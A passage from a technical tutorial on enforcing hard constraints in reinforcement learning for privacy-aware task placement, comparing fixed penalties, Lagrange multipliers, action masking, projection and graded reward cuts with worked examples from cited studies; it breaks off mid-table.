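| 1 for resting at the target height, 0 otherwise | Anything above 0 |
| 1 for being near the target height, at any speed | 111 |
| −1 for moving fast, plus a charge for using the thruster | 136 |

In the second row, a satellite that can no longer avoid failure can still collect rewards as it flies past the target. In the third, staying safe can earn less total reward than crashing early. Both rewards seem like sensible ways to speed up learning, but each raises the necessary penalty to more than 100 times the size of a typical reward. A designer who adds a progress reward should therefore recalculate the penalty.

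The threshold also grows exponentially with the delay before failure, so Massiani and colleagues recommend penalizing the earliest state from which failure is certain. In the reversed two-task example, a program with advance information that a private task is coming can apply the penalty as soon as task 2 takes the last place on A, so the penalty doesn't need to be larger to allow for delay.

A larger penalty is harmless only if some policy can avoid failure with certainty. Suppose every option carries some risk. Option X earns 3 and leaks an image 1% of the time, while option Y earns 0.5 and leaks 0.9% of the time. A leak earns −p instead of the option's usual reward. The agent prefers X until p reaches about 2,475, then switches to Y, giving up five-sixths of its reward to prevent one leak in a thousand attempts. That may be the right decision, but the designer has to make it, because no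 threshold determines how large p should be.

### Why a larger penalty does harm in practice

The proofs describe an agent that has already found the best policy. An agent that is still learning makes mistakes, and a large penalty can teach it to avoid the task.

Suppose a task takes ten steps and earns 10 on completion, a violation ends the episode with a penalty of p, and doing nothing earns 0. While the agent is exploring, 5% of its steps break a limit by accident, so it completes the task in about 60% of attempts and its average return is about 6 − 0.4p. If p is above 15, that average is negative and doing nothing earns more. A policy-gradient agent learns from the returns of its own exploratory behaviour, so it may settle on doing nothing and never become skilled enough to complete the task safely.

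Neural networks add a problem of scale. A network that estimates values usually learns by reducing its squared error. If it is 1% off on a penalty of −1,000, the squared error is 100. If it mistakes a reward of 0.5 for one of 3, the squared error is only 6.25. Training therefore spends most of its effort on the exact size of the disaster and little on telling a good device from a mediocre one. Massiani and colleagues mention both poor exploration and numerical trouble as reasons to choose the smallest penalty that is large enough. (Results for several penalty sizes in a strategy game appear in the next section.)

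### Estimating the smallest sufficient penalty

Nangue Tasse and colleagues, whose lava maze showed slower learning with larger penalties, tried to have the agent find the right size itself. Their **Minmax penalty** applies when a violation ends the episode, and it allows for randomness. The reward for a violation has to be below

(R_min − R_max) × D / C

or below R_min, if that is lower. D, the "diameter", is the largest expected number of steps before an episode ends, over all starting states and all policies that eventually finish. C here is the "controllability", which measures how much the choice of policy changes the chance of ending safely. It is 1 when nothing is random and approaches 0 as actions lose their influence. With rewards between −0.1 and 1, a diameter of 20 and no randomness, the formula gives −22. If C is 0.1, it gives −220.

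They prove that an optimal policy then has the lowest possible chance of a violation, whatever the task rewards. They also claim that any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe, but that can't be true in general, because no penalty is needed when the safe route already earns more than the unsafe one. The formula gives a penalty that is large enough, though a smaller one may also work.

Calculating D and C exactly would mean examining every policy, so the practical version uses the agent's own value estimates. The program tracks the highest and lowest values estimated so far and sets the reward for a violation to the lowest minus the highest. If the lowest is −1.2 and the highest is 0.8, a violation earns −2. The method leaves out C, but accidental violations reduce the lowest estimate, so the penalty still grows in random environments. In the lava maze, the agent learned larger penalties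 as the researchers made its movements more random.

One weakness of this penalty is that it can only grow. The program keeps the most extreme values so far, so a single wild estimate early in training permanently raises the penalty.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a series of goals without hitting obstacles, where any collision ended the episode. Agents trained with a standard algorithm and two constrained ones, including one with a Lagrange multiplier, still collided often, even though the constrained methods had a cost limit of zero. The agent with the estimated penalty failed far less often and still learned to reach the goals, though its returns were lower. The method treats all violations as equally bad and doesn't cover violations that don't end the episode, such as a leaked image in the middle of a batch.

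### Agents that keep some randomness

Many current algorithms use **entropy regularisation**, a bonus for keeping the policy random, which helps exploration. A "temperature" α sets the size of the bonus. The best policy under this objective chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/α), where Q is the action's value with future bonuses included. No finite Q makes that probability zero, so the agent will sometimes choose a forbidden action however large the penalty is.

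*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) proves that a penalty can still make the probability of each such action as small as the designer likes. With two actions whose values differ by 5, the agent picks the worse one 0.7% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 7.6% of the time at a temperature of 2. To hold the rate at 0.1%, the gap has to be about 6.9 times the temperature, so the penalty has to grow with the temperature α. Even a 0.1% rate adds up over the many placements in a layer.

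The remedy is to switch off the policy's randomness after training. The researchers also show that the **mode** of the policy, which always takes the most likely action, is completely safe once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold. This makes the agent safe once it is deployed, but not during training.

The randomness also has a benefit: a safe agent has fewer actions to choose from near a limit, so the bonus encourages it to stay away from it. In tests on a pendulum and a hopping robot, with penalties of 90 and 500, agents trained at higher temperatures tolerated more disturbance to their actions, but at high temperatures some of the hopping robots learned to stand still.

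### Penalties that adjust during training

A **Lagrange multiplier** spares the designer from choosing a size. The agent maximizes its reward minus λ times a cost. After each round of training, the program measures the average cost J, compares it with the limit d, and adjusts λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J − d))

The penalty rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under. The step size η is separate from the agent's learning rate.

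Suppose an agent can follow a fast plan that earns 10 and costs 5, or a slow plan that earns 4 and costs 1. The average cost may be at most 3. The fast plan is better as long as 10 − 5λ > 4 − λ, which means λ below 1.5. With η = 0.4 and an agent that fully adapts between updates, training goes like this:

| Round | λ | Plan | Cost | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Fast | 5 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | Fast | 5 | 1.6 |
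| 3 | 1.6 | Slow | 1 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.8 | Fast | 5 | 1.6 |

From round 2 on, the agent alternates between the two plans. Its average cost is exactly 3, as required, but its cost exceeds 3 in every other round. Reducing η to 0.04 doesn't stop the alternation, and it makes the agent follow the fast plan for 19 rounds before first switching. Real agents change more gradually, but the multiplier still rises only after violations occur, and it stays high for a while after they stop.

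The rule responds only to J, which is an average, so a multiplier can't tell a policy that always costs 3 from one that costs 1 and 5 in turn. (The earlier discussion of expected limits explains why no single penalty can either.)

For a hard limit, the designer can count violations as the cost and set d to 0. J − d is then never negative, so λ never falls. The updates automatically search for a large enough fixed penalty, and λ stops rising only when the violations stop. If random exploration keeps causing violations, λ keeps growing until it reaches any cap the program sets.

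Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, try to reduce the delay. Their method adds an immediate correction to the multiplier whenever the agent is over the limit:

effective λ = λ + αg / s²

Here g is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit, s is how fast the cost changes as the policy's parameters change, and α is a setting between 0 and 1, unrelated to the temperature above. The correction is small when s is large, because a strong push would overshoot. With g = 5 and α = 0.3, the correction is 0.375 when s = 2 and 6 when s = 0.5. It becomes zero as soon as the agent meets the limit, so it doesn't change which policies solve the original problem.

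Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with 11 other methods on nine simulated robot tasks, with a limit of 25 on the average cost per episode. On the four navigation tasks, CSPO had the highest return of the methods that met the limit. In one of them, PointGoal, its return was 23.8 at a cost of 23.7, while a standard multiplier method had a return of 21.8 at a cost of 22. But on HalfCheetah, a running task, CSPO had a return of about 2,010, while another method reached 2,870 within the limit.

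These are still averages, so an agent can meet the limit on average but exceed it in many episodes, as in the car-driving experiment described earlier. Belouadah and colleagues report a violation frequency, but it is the share of training epochs in which the *average* cost was too high. They also warn that the steepness estimate becomes noisy when costs are sparse, and rare privacy leaks produce sparse costs.

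### Limiting average delay and putting a price on privacy

Wang and colleagues use a multiplier in a problem similar to RL-DistPrivacy's. In their simulation, 50 users each run the first layers of a neural network on their own device and send the result to one of ten nearby servers, which runs the rest. Cutting the network at a deeper layer protects the image better but uses more of the device's energy. For VGG16, the server can reconstruct the image with an SSIM of 0.99 when the cut is after layer 2, 0.59 after layer 8 and 0.35 after layer 14.

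The agents minimize 5 times a privacy cost plus 5 times the energy in joules, while keeping the average delay below 3 seconds. The privacy cost is the SSIM multiplied by the amount of data and by a weight for how much the user cares about privacy. The multiplier starts at 0.01, has a step size of 0.01 and stays between 0 and 100. Storage is the exception, because the program never offers a server a model that doesn't fit.

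Wang and colleagues compared the full method, HC-MAPPO-L, with three simple rules (run everything on the device, run everything on the server, or cut as deep as the delay limit seems to allow) and with four variants of their own method. The learning methods had these average delays at the end of training:

| Method | Multiplier? | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| HC-MAPPO-L (full method) | Yes | 2.74 s |
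| Agents that train independently | Yes | 2.65 s |
| Simple rules for storing models and sharing resources | Yes | 2.94 s |
| Full method without the multiplier | No | 4.38 s |
| Independent agents without the multiplier | No | 4.76 s |

Of the five methods, only the three with a multiplier met the limit. The full method also had the lowest overall cost, and it met every limit the researchers tried between 2 and 4 seconds. The independent agents exceeded the stricter limits by 12–29%.

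The comparison provides only limited evidence about fixed penalties. The users' reward already includes a fixed penalty for each delay beyond 3 seconds. If the variants without a multiplier kept that penalty, as their description suggests, the experiment shows that this particular penalty was too small. Wang and colleagues did not test a larger one.

Some requests probably still took longer than 3 seconds under the full method, even though the average was 2.74. Its privacy cost was 10.09 and its energy use 14.87 joules, which at a weight of 5 each come to about 125. The reported total was 131, and the difference probably comes from the penalty for individual late requests. Wang and colleagues argue that occasional late answers are tolerable, because guaranteeing that every request is on time would mean reserving resources for the worst case.

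That is reasonable for delay, but the design sets no limit on how much private information can leak to a server. A cap of 0.4 on SSIM would forbid cutting VGG16 after layer 8. Here, the agent may cut there, or even after layer 2, if doing so saves enough energy. How well a picture is protected therefore depends on the hardware. In one test, the average privacy cost was 18.7 when users had slow devices and 12.1 when they had fast ones. Protection also depends on the privacy weight, which makes the same leak count 2.6 times as much for the most concerned users as for the least concerned. A hard cap would protect all users equally, but those with slow devices would wait longer or get no answer.

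### If-then limits

Some limits apply only in certain circumstances. A health authority might decide that if one district receives more than a certain amount of medicine, another must receive a minimum amount. In *Situational-Constrained Sequential Resources Allocation via Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) call these **situational constraints**.

"If P, then Q" holds whenever P is false or Q is true, so the agent needs to achieve only one of the two. An ordinary multiplier method would give each its own penalty and push the agent to satisfy both. Zhang and colleagues also keep a penalty factor for each alternative and adjust it as a multiplier, but they apply only one at a time, chosen at random with probability inversely proportional to its factor. If the factors are 1 and 4, they enforce the first alternative 80% of the time and the second 20%.

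The randomness matters because the alternative that looks closest to being satisfied may be impossible to satisfy. When the researchers always chose the alternative with the smaller penalty, small violations remained, averaging 0.7 and 0.3 instead of 0.

They tested the method on medical supplies in Beijing during the COVID-19 pandemic and on pesticide spraying over farmland in Saskatchewan, with ten runs each. The violation figures measure how far the allocation was from meeting the constraint, and the reward is negative because every unit of resources costs something.

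| Task | Violation, no constraints | Violation, SCRL | Reward, no constraints | Reward, SCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, one if-then limit | 4.8 | 0.0 | −2.1 | −13.1 |
| Medical, fairness and minimum supply together | 54.0 | 37.2 | −2.1 | −9.6 |
| Farming, one if-then limit | 4.9 | 0.01 | −2.1 | −45.4 |
| Farming, fairness and minimum supply together | 19.5 | 4.3 | −2.1 | −24.5 |

Zhang and colleagues' method, SCRL, almost eliminated violations of the if-then limits but used considerably more resources. It still left large violations when the agent had to satisfy both fairness and minimum supply, which the researchers say may be impossible in some cases. A penalty can't create a feasible solution where none exists, and a growing multiplier could mean either that the agent is learning slowly or that there is no feasible solution.

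In the medical task with one if-then limit, an older method that enforced only one preselected alternative also reached zero violations and earned a reward of −14.7. If a designer already knows which alternative is achievable, enforcing only that one may be enough. The gap between the methods was larger on a third kind of task, where the agent had to ensure fairness only if it couldn't meet the minimum supply. In the farming version, both methods reached zero violations, but SCRL's reward was −9.5 and the older method's was −31.3.

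All these limits apply to average allocations. An if-then limit that must hold at every step needs no special method, because the program can test it before each placement as long as the state records what each device holds. For example, a designer might rule that a device holding more than four maps from one layer may take none from the next, since an attacker can combine layers.

### Choosing between a fixed and an adaptive penalty

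A fixed penalty is usually the better choice for a hard limit that some policy can meet with certainty. The designer can calculate the penalty from the range of rewards, the discount factor and the longest delay before a violation, then add a modest margin. If the result is hundreds of times larger than the ordinary rewards, applying the penalty earlier or raising the discount factor is better than training with a penalty that large.

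An adaptive penalty suits a limit on an average, such as mean delay or monthly energy use, because the right penalty size then depends on what the agent can achieve, which the designer rarely knows beforehand.

When the limit is hard but the delay is unknown, the designer can combine a multiplier with a fixed penalty. The designer runs a trial with the multiplier and a limit of zero violations, notes the multiplier's value when violations stop, and trains the final agent with a fixed penalty slightly above that value. If violations never stop, the designer should check whether a feasible policy exists before raising the penalty further.

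## Removing infeasible actions before the agent chooses

With a zeroed reward or a penalty, the agent has to break a limit before it can learn to avoid breaking it. If the program can test actions in advance, it can instead remove the infeasible ones from the agent's options, which is called **action masking**. This works for most limits in task placement, because the program can check how much memory a device has left and how many private maps it holds before the agent chooses.

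In the two-task example, per-step zeroing led the agent to expose private task 1 to keep device A free for task 2. With a mask, A is the only option for task 1, which leaves B as the only option for task 2. The agent follows the feasible plan from the first episode, and the designer has no penalty to tune.

### How a mask works

A policy network usually gives each action a score, called a **logit**. The softmax function then makes each action's probability proportional to e^(logit). *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) illustrates masking with four actions, each with a logit of 1. The agent picks a₀ and earns a reward of 1. If a₂ is invalid, the program replaces its logit with a very large negative number before applying softmax.

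| | a₀ | a₁ | a₂ (invalid) | a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit without mask | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gradient | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Logit with mask | 1 | 1 | −100,000,000 | 1 |
| Probability | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Gradient | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0.00 | −0.33 |

The gradient is the direction in which the update moves each logit. It is zero for a₂ because softmax now receives a constant in place of the network's logit. Changing that logit would not affect the probabilities, so the update does not move it.

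Huang and Ontañón prove that the policy-gradient update remains correct when a mask is imposed from outside the network. The policy gradient theorem requires the action probabilities to be differentiable with respect to the network's parameters. In any given state, the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable. The network and the mask together therefore form a policy, and the update is that policy's gradient.

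This holds only if the update also uses the masked probabilities. An easy mistake, which Huang and Ontañón call naive masking, is to choose actions with the mask but compute the gradient without it. Suppose every valid action in the example earns 1, so the agent has no reason to prefer any of them. The correct update leaves all the logits unchanged on average. The naive update lowers the logit of the invalid action, a₂, by 0.25 times the learning rate and raises the others by about 0.08 times the learning rate. If every reward were −1, the naive update would raise the logit of a₂.

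Q-learning has no logits, so the program chooses the feasible action with the highest value. It must also take the maximum in the update over feasible actions only. If the feasible actions in the next state have values of −2 and −3 but an infeasible one still has its starting value of 0, an unrestricted maximum would use the 0, which the agent can never earn.

Random exploration also has to draw only from feasible actions. An agent with ε = 0.01 has only a 53% chance of placing 64 maps without a random draw, but this restriction makes the random draws harmless. In the 20-placement example, where a random agent succeeded about once in a million episodes, a masked agent would succeed every time.

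### Masking, penalties and zero reward in the same task

Huang and Ontañón compared these approaches most directly, using µRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. The agent gets a reward of 1 when a worker harvests a resource and another 1 when the worker brings it back to the base. An episode lasts at most 200 steps.

At each step the agent selects the square of the unit that should act, then the type of action and details such as its direction. Usually only two squares are valid choices, the ones containing the base and a worker. A randomly chosen square is then valid 12.5% of the time on a 4 by 4 map, but only about 0.35% of the time on a 24 by 24 map.

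The agents learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. Each agent trained for 500,000 steps, and the results are averages over four random seeds. Without a mask, each invalid action added 0, −0.01, −0.1 or −1 to the reward, depending on the setting. A penalty of 0 is close to per-step zeroing, since the game discards the action and the agent earns nothing from it.

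These are the average returns over the last ten episodes, where 40 counts as solving the task:

| Treatment of invalid actions | 4×4 | 10×10 | 16×16 | 24×24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 0 | 30.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Penalty of 0.01 | 40.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Penalty of 0.1 | 30.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Penalty of 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Mask | 40.00 | 40.00 | 40.00 | 40.00 |

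On the smallest map, a small penalty worked as well as the mask but took 14.3% of the training steps to solve the task, compared with 8.7% for the mask. On the larger maps, no unmasked agent averaged more than 1.

The unmasked agents failed in different ways. When invalid actions earned a reward of 0, the agent on the largest map still picked an invalid unit about 198 times per episode at the end of training, so it had learned almost nothing. With penalties of 0.01 and 0.1, the agents almost never picked an invalid unit on any map, but they also harvested almost nothing on the three larger maps.

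The size of the penalties probably explains this. On the largest map, an untrained agent picks an invalid unit at nearly every step, so a penalty of 0.01 adds up to about −2 per episode and a penalty of 1 to about −200, while the first harvest earns only 1. The easiest way for the agent to improve is therefore to stop giving invalid orders, for instance by selecting the base and leaving it idle. An agent that settles on this rarely discovers that workers can earn rewards. A designer who monitored only the violation rate would think training had gone well.

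Unmasked agents found their first reward within 3.5% of training, or about 17,000 steps, in every setting. Masked agents found theirs within 0.08%, or about 400 steps. The delay that Huang and Ontañón emphasize can't fully explain why the unmasked agents failed, because they had most of their training left after that first reward and still didn't build on it. (In the paper's text, the 3.43% on the 10×10 map is for the penalty of 0.01, but the table lists 1.57% for that penalty and 3.43% for the penalty of 1.)

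Masking the largest source of invalid actions was enough, even though some invalid actions remained. On the 24×24 map, an action's parts can be combined in about three billion ways, so the network chooses each part separately. The mask covered only the acting unit's square and the attack target, so the agent could still send a worker to harvest in a direction with no resources.

The naive version also did well, with returns of 59.61, 40, 40 and 38.50 from the smallest map to the largest. On the smallest map it learned to harvest resources on the far side. But its policy changed much more between updates than with the correct mask, and on the largest map it took 49% of the training steps to solve the task, compared with 18%.

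In the game µRTS, unlike in task placement, an invalid order only wastes a step, so the agent never gains by giving one. The experiment therefore tests how well an agent explores among many useless actions, not whether a penalty can deter a violation that increases its reward, such as exposing task 1 to keep device A free. With four seeds, a single failed run also changes the average a lot. The 30.00 for a penalty of 0.1 could be the average of three runs that scored 40 and one that scored 0.

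### What happens without the mask

Huang and Ontañón also trained agents with the mask and then tested them without it.

| Map | Return with mask | Return after removing it | Invalid units picked per episode after removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40 | 33.5 | 81 |
| 10×10 | 40 | 25.9 | 137 |
| 16×16 | 40 | 17.3 | 166 |
| 24×24 | 40 | 17.4 | 151 |

They conclude that these agents still do much better than agents trained with penalties. That is true on the three larger maps, but on the 4×4 map the agent with a penalty of 0.01 scored 40.

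For a hard constraint, the last column matters more. An agent trained with a mask doesn't learn which actions are infeasible, because the gradient for those actions is always zero. The 151 invalid orders in the game did no harm, but in task placement each invalid placement could expose a private image. The mask therefore has to stay on after training, and the deployed system needs the same up-to-date information about free memory and privacy caps that the simulator had.

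*Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (Lassoued, Lier and Schwung, 2026) proposes reducing this dependence by adding a term to the training loss. The term equals a weight λ times the total probability that the unmasked network gives to invalid actions. In the four-action example with λ = 1, it lowers the logit of a₂ by 0.19 times the learning rate. This effect shrinks as the probability falls, and at 1% it is only about 0.01 times the learning rate. The network may therefore learn to avoid most invalid actions, but the term alone can't guarantee that it avoids all of them. The method also brings back a weight to tune, λ.

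They have the network learn masks only for permanent rules, such as the order in which a job visits the machines. They see no benefit in having it learn the mask for a machine breakdown, because a breakdown is an external event.

### Masks in scheduling and edge computing

In job-shop scheduling, each job consists of operations that must run in a fixed order on particular machines. Lassoued and colleagues simulate the shop with a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places when certain conditions hold. Those conditions determine which jobs the agent may select next, so the simulator produces the mask without extra rules.

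They tested the mask on a problem with 15 jobs, 15 machines and random breakdowns, over five million training steps. Without the mask, the program replaced each invalid choice with a random valid one, and training was less stable and ended with a lower reward. They left out a penalty, partly because it would have lowered the unmasked agent's measured reward and made the masked agent look better. The result favours masking over random replacement but does not show how well a well-chosen penalty would have worked.

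A mask guarantees that a schedule is feasible, but not that it is good. The agent and the simple scheduling rules it was compared with all chose from the same list of valid actions. On the largest problems, with 100 jobs and 20 machines, the agent's average finishing time was 6,297 steps, the same as that of the rule that takes jobs in order of arrival.

In *Task Placement and Resource Allocation for Edge Machine Learning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) turned to masking after large penalties made training unstable. Their edge computing scheduler, TapFinger, chooses a machine learning task from a queue and decides how many processor cores and graphics processors (GPUs) to give it. They give no figures for the instability but suggest a plausible cause. A neural network estimates the values of similar actions together, so a large penalty for one allocation can also lower the estimates for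 its neighbours. For example, if only three GPUs are free, giving a task all three may be the best choice, but a severe penalty for trying to give it four can lower the estimated value of giving it three.

TapFinger chooses the task first and then masks the allocations that exceed the free resources or fall below the task's minimum. This order lets the resource mask depend on the task, which isn't possible when a network chooses all parts of an action at once. Suppose a cluster has 16 cores and 8 GPUs, of which 5 cores and 3 GPUs are free, and the task needs at least 2 cores and 1 GPU. Of the 128 ways to assign at least one core and one GPU, only 12 are feasible.

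RL-DistPrivacy's state already includes resource and privacy flags, which provide most of what a mask needs. If the action were a device number, the program could mask every device with a flag of 0. The reward applies the same tests, but only after the agent has chosen. With the mask, no placement would exceed the cap, and the 35% of VGG requests that failed would at worst be refused. Baccour and colleagues didn't try this, so the effect on latency is unknown.

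### Projection when there are too many actions to list

Masking requires a list of actions, but in some allocation problems the actions cannot be listed. Bhatia, Varakantham and Kumar (2018), in *Resource Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distributed 32 ambulances over 25 base stations and 760 bicycles over 95 docking stations. Their agent outputs each station's share of the vehicles. The shares must add up to 1, and each station or region can have a minimum and a maximum.

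One simple method is **projection**, which replaces an infeasible allocation with the nearest feasible one. Suppose the network proposes shares of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 for three stations, and the first may receive at most 0.5. The nearest feasible allocation is 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The program carries out that allocation, so the limits hold even while the agent is learning.

Bhatia and colleagues train two networks, an actor that proposes allocations and a critic that estimates their value. The actor learns to make proposals that the critic rates higher. But the critic has learned only from feasible allocations, so its estimate for the infeasible proposal of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 is unreliable. Raising the first share from 0.7 to 0.8 would change nothing, because the projection would still cut it to 0.5, yet the critic might rate the change as an improvement. To keep proposals close to feasible, Bhatia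 and colleagues added a penalty for infeasible ones to the actor's training. The penalty's weight was 1,000 for ambulances and 100,000 for bicycles, so it again had to be tuned for each problem.

They also built the limits into the actor in two ways. A modified softmax keeps every share within its bounds, but it works only for some combinations of bounds. The other method, an approximate projection layer, repeatedly sets out-of-bounds shares to the nearest bound and spreads the difference over the rest. The critic then evaluates a feasible allocation, and the actor receives a correct gradient because each step is differentiable. A share fixed at its bound gets a gradient of zero, like a masked action. The actor's early proposals were so far from feasible that this method still needed a penalty to learn efficiently.

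| Problem | Earlier method | Projection | Modified softmax | Projection layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulances, regular demand | 342.9 | 342.1 | 339.4 | 341.2 |
| Ambulances, random surges | 309.3 | 316.5 | 312.3 | 353.2 |
| Bicycles | −175 | −80.6 | −59.1 | −69.3 |

The ambulance scores count the emergencies reached in time, and the bicycle scores count lost customers as negative. The earlier method for ambulances ignored the bounds, which inflates its scores. Simple projection was never clearly the best, as expected from the gradient problem. But the modified softmax has correct gradients and did slightly worse than projection on both ambulance tasks, so the gradient problem can't explain all the differences.

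### A budget as a mask or as a penalty

A mask can also enforce a cumulative limit if the state includes the remaining budget. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (Mguni, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The agent may give insulin up to 40 times in 24 hours, and no more than 12 of those doses may be fast-acting. Once a budget runs out, the program allows only inaction for that type of insulin. Inaction is always feasible and uses none of the budget, so the agent can't exceed it.

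They then replaced this hard limit with a penalty term of weight 0.1 and kept the learning method, network and random seed the same.

| | Hard limit | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Doses per day | 40.0 | 82.6 |
| Time with blood sugar in the target range | 91.0% | 96.7% |
| Return | −28.3 | −29.0 |

The agent with the penalty controlled blood sugar better but used more than twice the permitted 40 doses. If 40 is a hard limit, its better control is irrelevant. But a designer who merely prefers to stay within 40 doses might decide to relax the limit, because enforcing it lowers time in range by 5.6 percentage points.

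Mguni and colleagues conclude that a penalty can't provide a guarantee at any weight they could reasonably tune. But they tested only one weight and one seed, and a larger weight would probably have reduced the number of doses. The agent with the penalty also couldn't observe how much of the budget it had used, so the experiment changed two things at once. The experiment shows that this penalty was too weak. The stronger argument for the mask is that it works without any weight.

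The mask doesn't teach the agent when to use its budget. Another agent with the same hard limit, which chose both types of insulin together at each step, kept blood sugar in range only 61% of the time. In one test it gave no insulin for more than six hours while blood sugar rose well above the target, although its whole budget was available. Over five seeds, this type of agent proposed doses beyond its budget at about half of all steps, and the program blocked them. Counting blocked proposals is an easy way to check whether an agent has learned to plan around a limit or is relying on the program to enforce it.

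Those agents also averaged 43.8 doses without breaking the limit of 40, apparently because the program counted the times at which the agent acted, so two types of insulin given together counted once. A mask enforces the limit as the program counts it, which may differ from what the designer intended.

### Limits that a mask can't test

Some violations become apparent only after the action. A link may have enough bandwidth when the agent chooses it and become congested a moment later because of other users. The program can mask any action that might break the limit in the worst case, which wastes capacity, or it can rely on a prediction, which makes the check only as reliable as that prediction. In the diabetes study, the program projects blood sugar 30 minutes ahead and blocks insulin if the level would fall too low.

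A designer can sometimes replace an unknown quantity with one the program can count, as Baccour and colleagues did when they turned their SSIM tolerance into a cap on maps. A mask can enforce that cap perfectly and still fail to protect the image if a better attack needs fewer maps.

A limit on an average can't become a mask in this way, because no single action breaks it, so a multiplier suits it better.

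Several agents acting at once can break a shared limit even if each has a correct mask. If a device has room for one more task, two agents may both see it as feasible and both use it. *Novel Multi-Agent Action Masked Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Industrial Assembly Lines* (Ali, Tirel and Hashim, 2025) gives each workstation its own agent and checks feasibility in sequence. A sequential check lets the program update the remaining capacity after each choice, so the second agent no longer sees the device as available. However, it also means the agents can't choose independently.

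TapFinger's clusters choose tasks at the same time, and a coordinator resolves conflicts. If two clusters select the same task, the coordinator gives it to one of them. In the first version, the other cluster had to wait for the next scheduling interval. In a later version, Li and colleagues let that cluster choose again within the same interval, which adds about 150 milliseconds.

Even with the mask, the agent can reach a **dead end**, a state in which every action is infeasible. In the reversed two-task example, the mask allows the agent to put task 2 on A because that action is feasible, but private task 1 then has no feasible placement.

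A simple implementation of the mask fails when every action is infeasible. If the program replaces all four logits in the softmax example with the same large negative number, they are equal again, and each action has a probability of 0.25. The agent then picks an infeasible action at random.

One solution is to mask actions that lead to dead ends. If a private task is known to be coming, the program can reserve the last place on A for it. With many tasks and devices, checking whether all the tasks still fit is a packing problem that can take too long to solve exactly, so the program may have to reserve an approximate amount of space instead.

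The other solution is to add an action that declines the task and is always feasible. The designer then has to choose the reward for declining. If it is 0, the best policy in the two-task example is to decline private task 1 and put task 2 on A for a reward of 3, because serving both tasks earns only 1.5. Serving both becomes the better choice only if the penalty for declining is more than 1.5, the same amount a replacement penalty had to exceed to prevent the privacy violation. But setting the penalty for declining too low only leaves a task unserved, while a replacement penalty that is too low exposes private data.

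## Cutting reward in proportion to the violation

A mask can't block a violation that appears only after the action, such as when a link turns out to be congested. Zeroing the reward can punish the violation, but it punishes slight and severe overloads equally. An alternative is to cut the reward by a fraction that grows with the size of the violation.

Chane-Sane and colleagues developed this idea into a method called **Constraints as Terminations**, which they used to train the four-legged robot described earlier.

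### One update, step by step

For each constraint i, the program measures the violation cᵢ, which is the amount by which the action exceeds the limit, or 0 if it doesn't. It also keeps a running maximum mᵢ of how large that violation tends to get. After each batch of experience, it updates this to

mᵢ ← τmᵢ + (1 − τ) × (largest violation of constraint i in the batch)

where τ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the maximum changes. The termination probability for the step is then

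δ = the largest value, over all constraints, of pᵢ × min(1, cᵢ / mᵢ)

where pᵢ is a cap that the designer chooses for each constraint. The program multiplies the current reward by 1 − δ and tells the learning algorithm that the episode ended here with probability δ, which multiplies the value of everything afterwards by 1 − δ too. The simulation itself carries on. (One sentence in the paper has the reward multiplied by δ, but the algorithm correctly uses 1 − δ.)

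Suppose a placement slightly overloads a device's memory and badly overloads its link, and both constraints have a cap of 0.25.

| | Memory | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | 2 MB | 6 Mbit/s |
| Running maximum | 40 MB | 10 Mbit/s |
| Violation as a share of the maximum | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Multiplied by the cap | 0.0125 | 0.15 |

The larger result is 0.15, so δ = 0.15. If the placement has a base reward of 3, the agent receives 2.55. If the next state is worth 10 and the discount factor is 0.95, the next state contributes 0.95 × 0.85 × 10 = 8.075 instead of 9.5. The total is 10.625 instead of 12.5, a cut of 15%. Zeroing rewards for the rest of the episode would have reduced the total to 0.

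Dividing by the running maximum puts megabytes and megabits on one scale. It also makes the method stricter as the agent improves. Once the worst bandwidth overload has fallen to 6 Mbit/s, an overload of that size cuts the reward by the full 25%.

Because only the largest result counts, the memory overload has no effect here. The agent would gain nothing by fixing it until the bandwidth overload fell below 0.5 Mbit/s. As with zeroing, the returns must be positive, because a 15% cut would raise a return of −12.5 to about −10.6.

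### Why the cut needs a cap

Chane-Sane and colleagues compared four methods of training the robot to walk on flat ground in simulation, with four training runs per method. The torque column shows the share of time that at least one joint exceeded its torque limit of 3 newton-metres.

| Method | Total reward | Time over the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| End all future reward at any violation | 0 | – |
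| Graded cuts, with a cap of 1 for every constraint | 0 | – |
| N-P3O, a penalty-based method | 593.2 | 8% |
| Constraints as Terminations | 682.9 | 0.5% |

In the second row, the reward cuts were already proportional to the violation and the robot still learned nothing, so making cuts proportional wasn't enough on its own.

The number of constraints probably explains why. Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that with more than 60 constraints, an untrained robot is always breaking at least one, so all-or-nothing termination removes every reward. Grading helps less than it might because δ depends on the worst violation, and with 60 constraints at least one violation is nearly always large. If each violation were equally likely to be anywhere between zero and its running maximum, the worst of 60 would average 98% of its maximum.

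| Cap | Average cut per step | Share of a reward left after ten such cuts |
|---|---|---|
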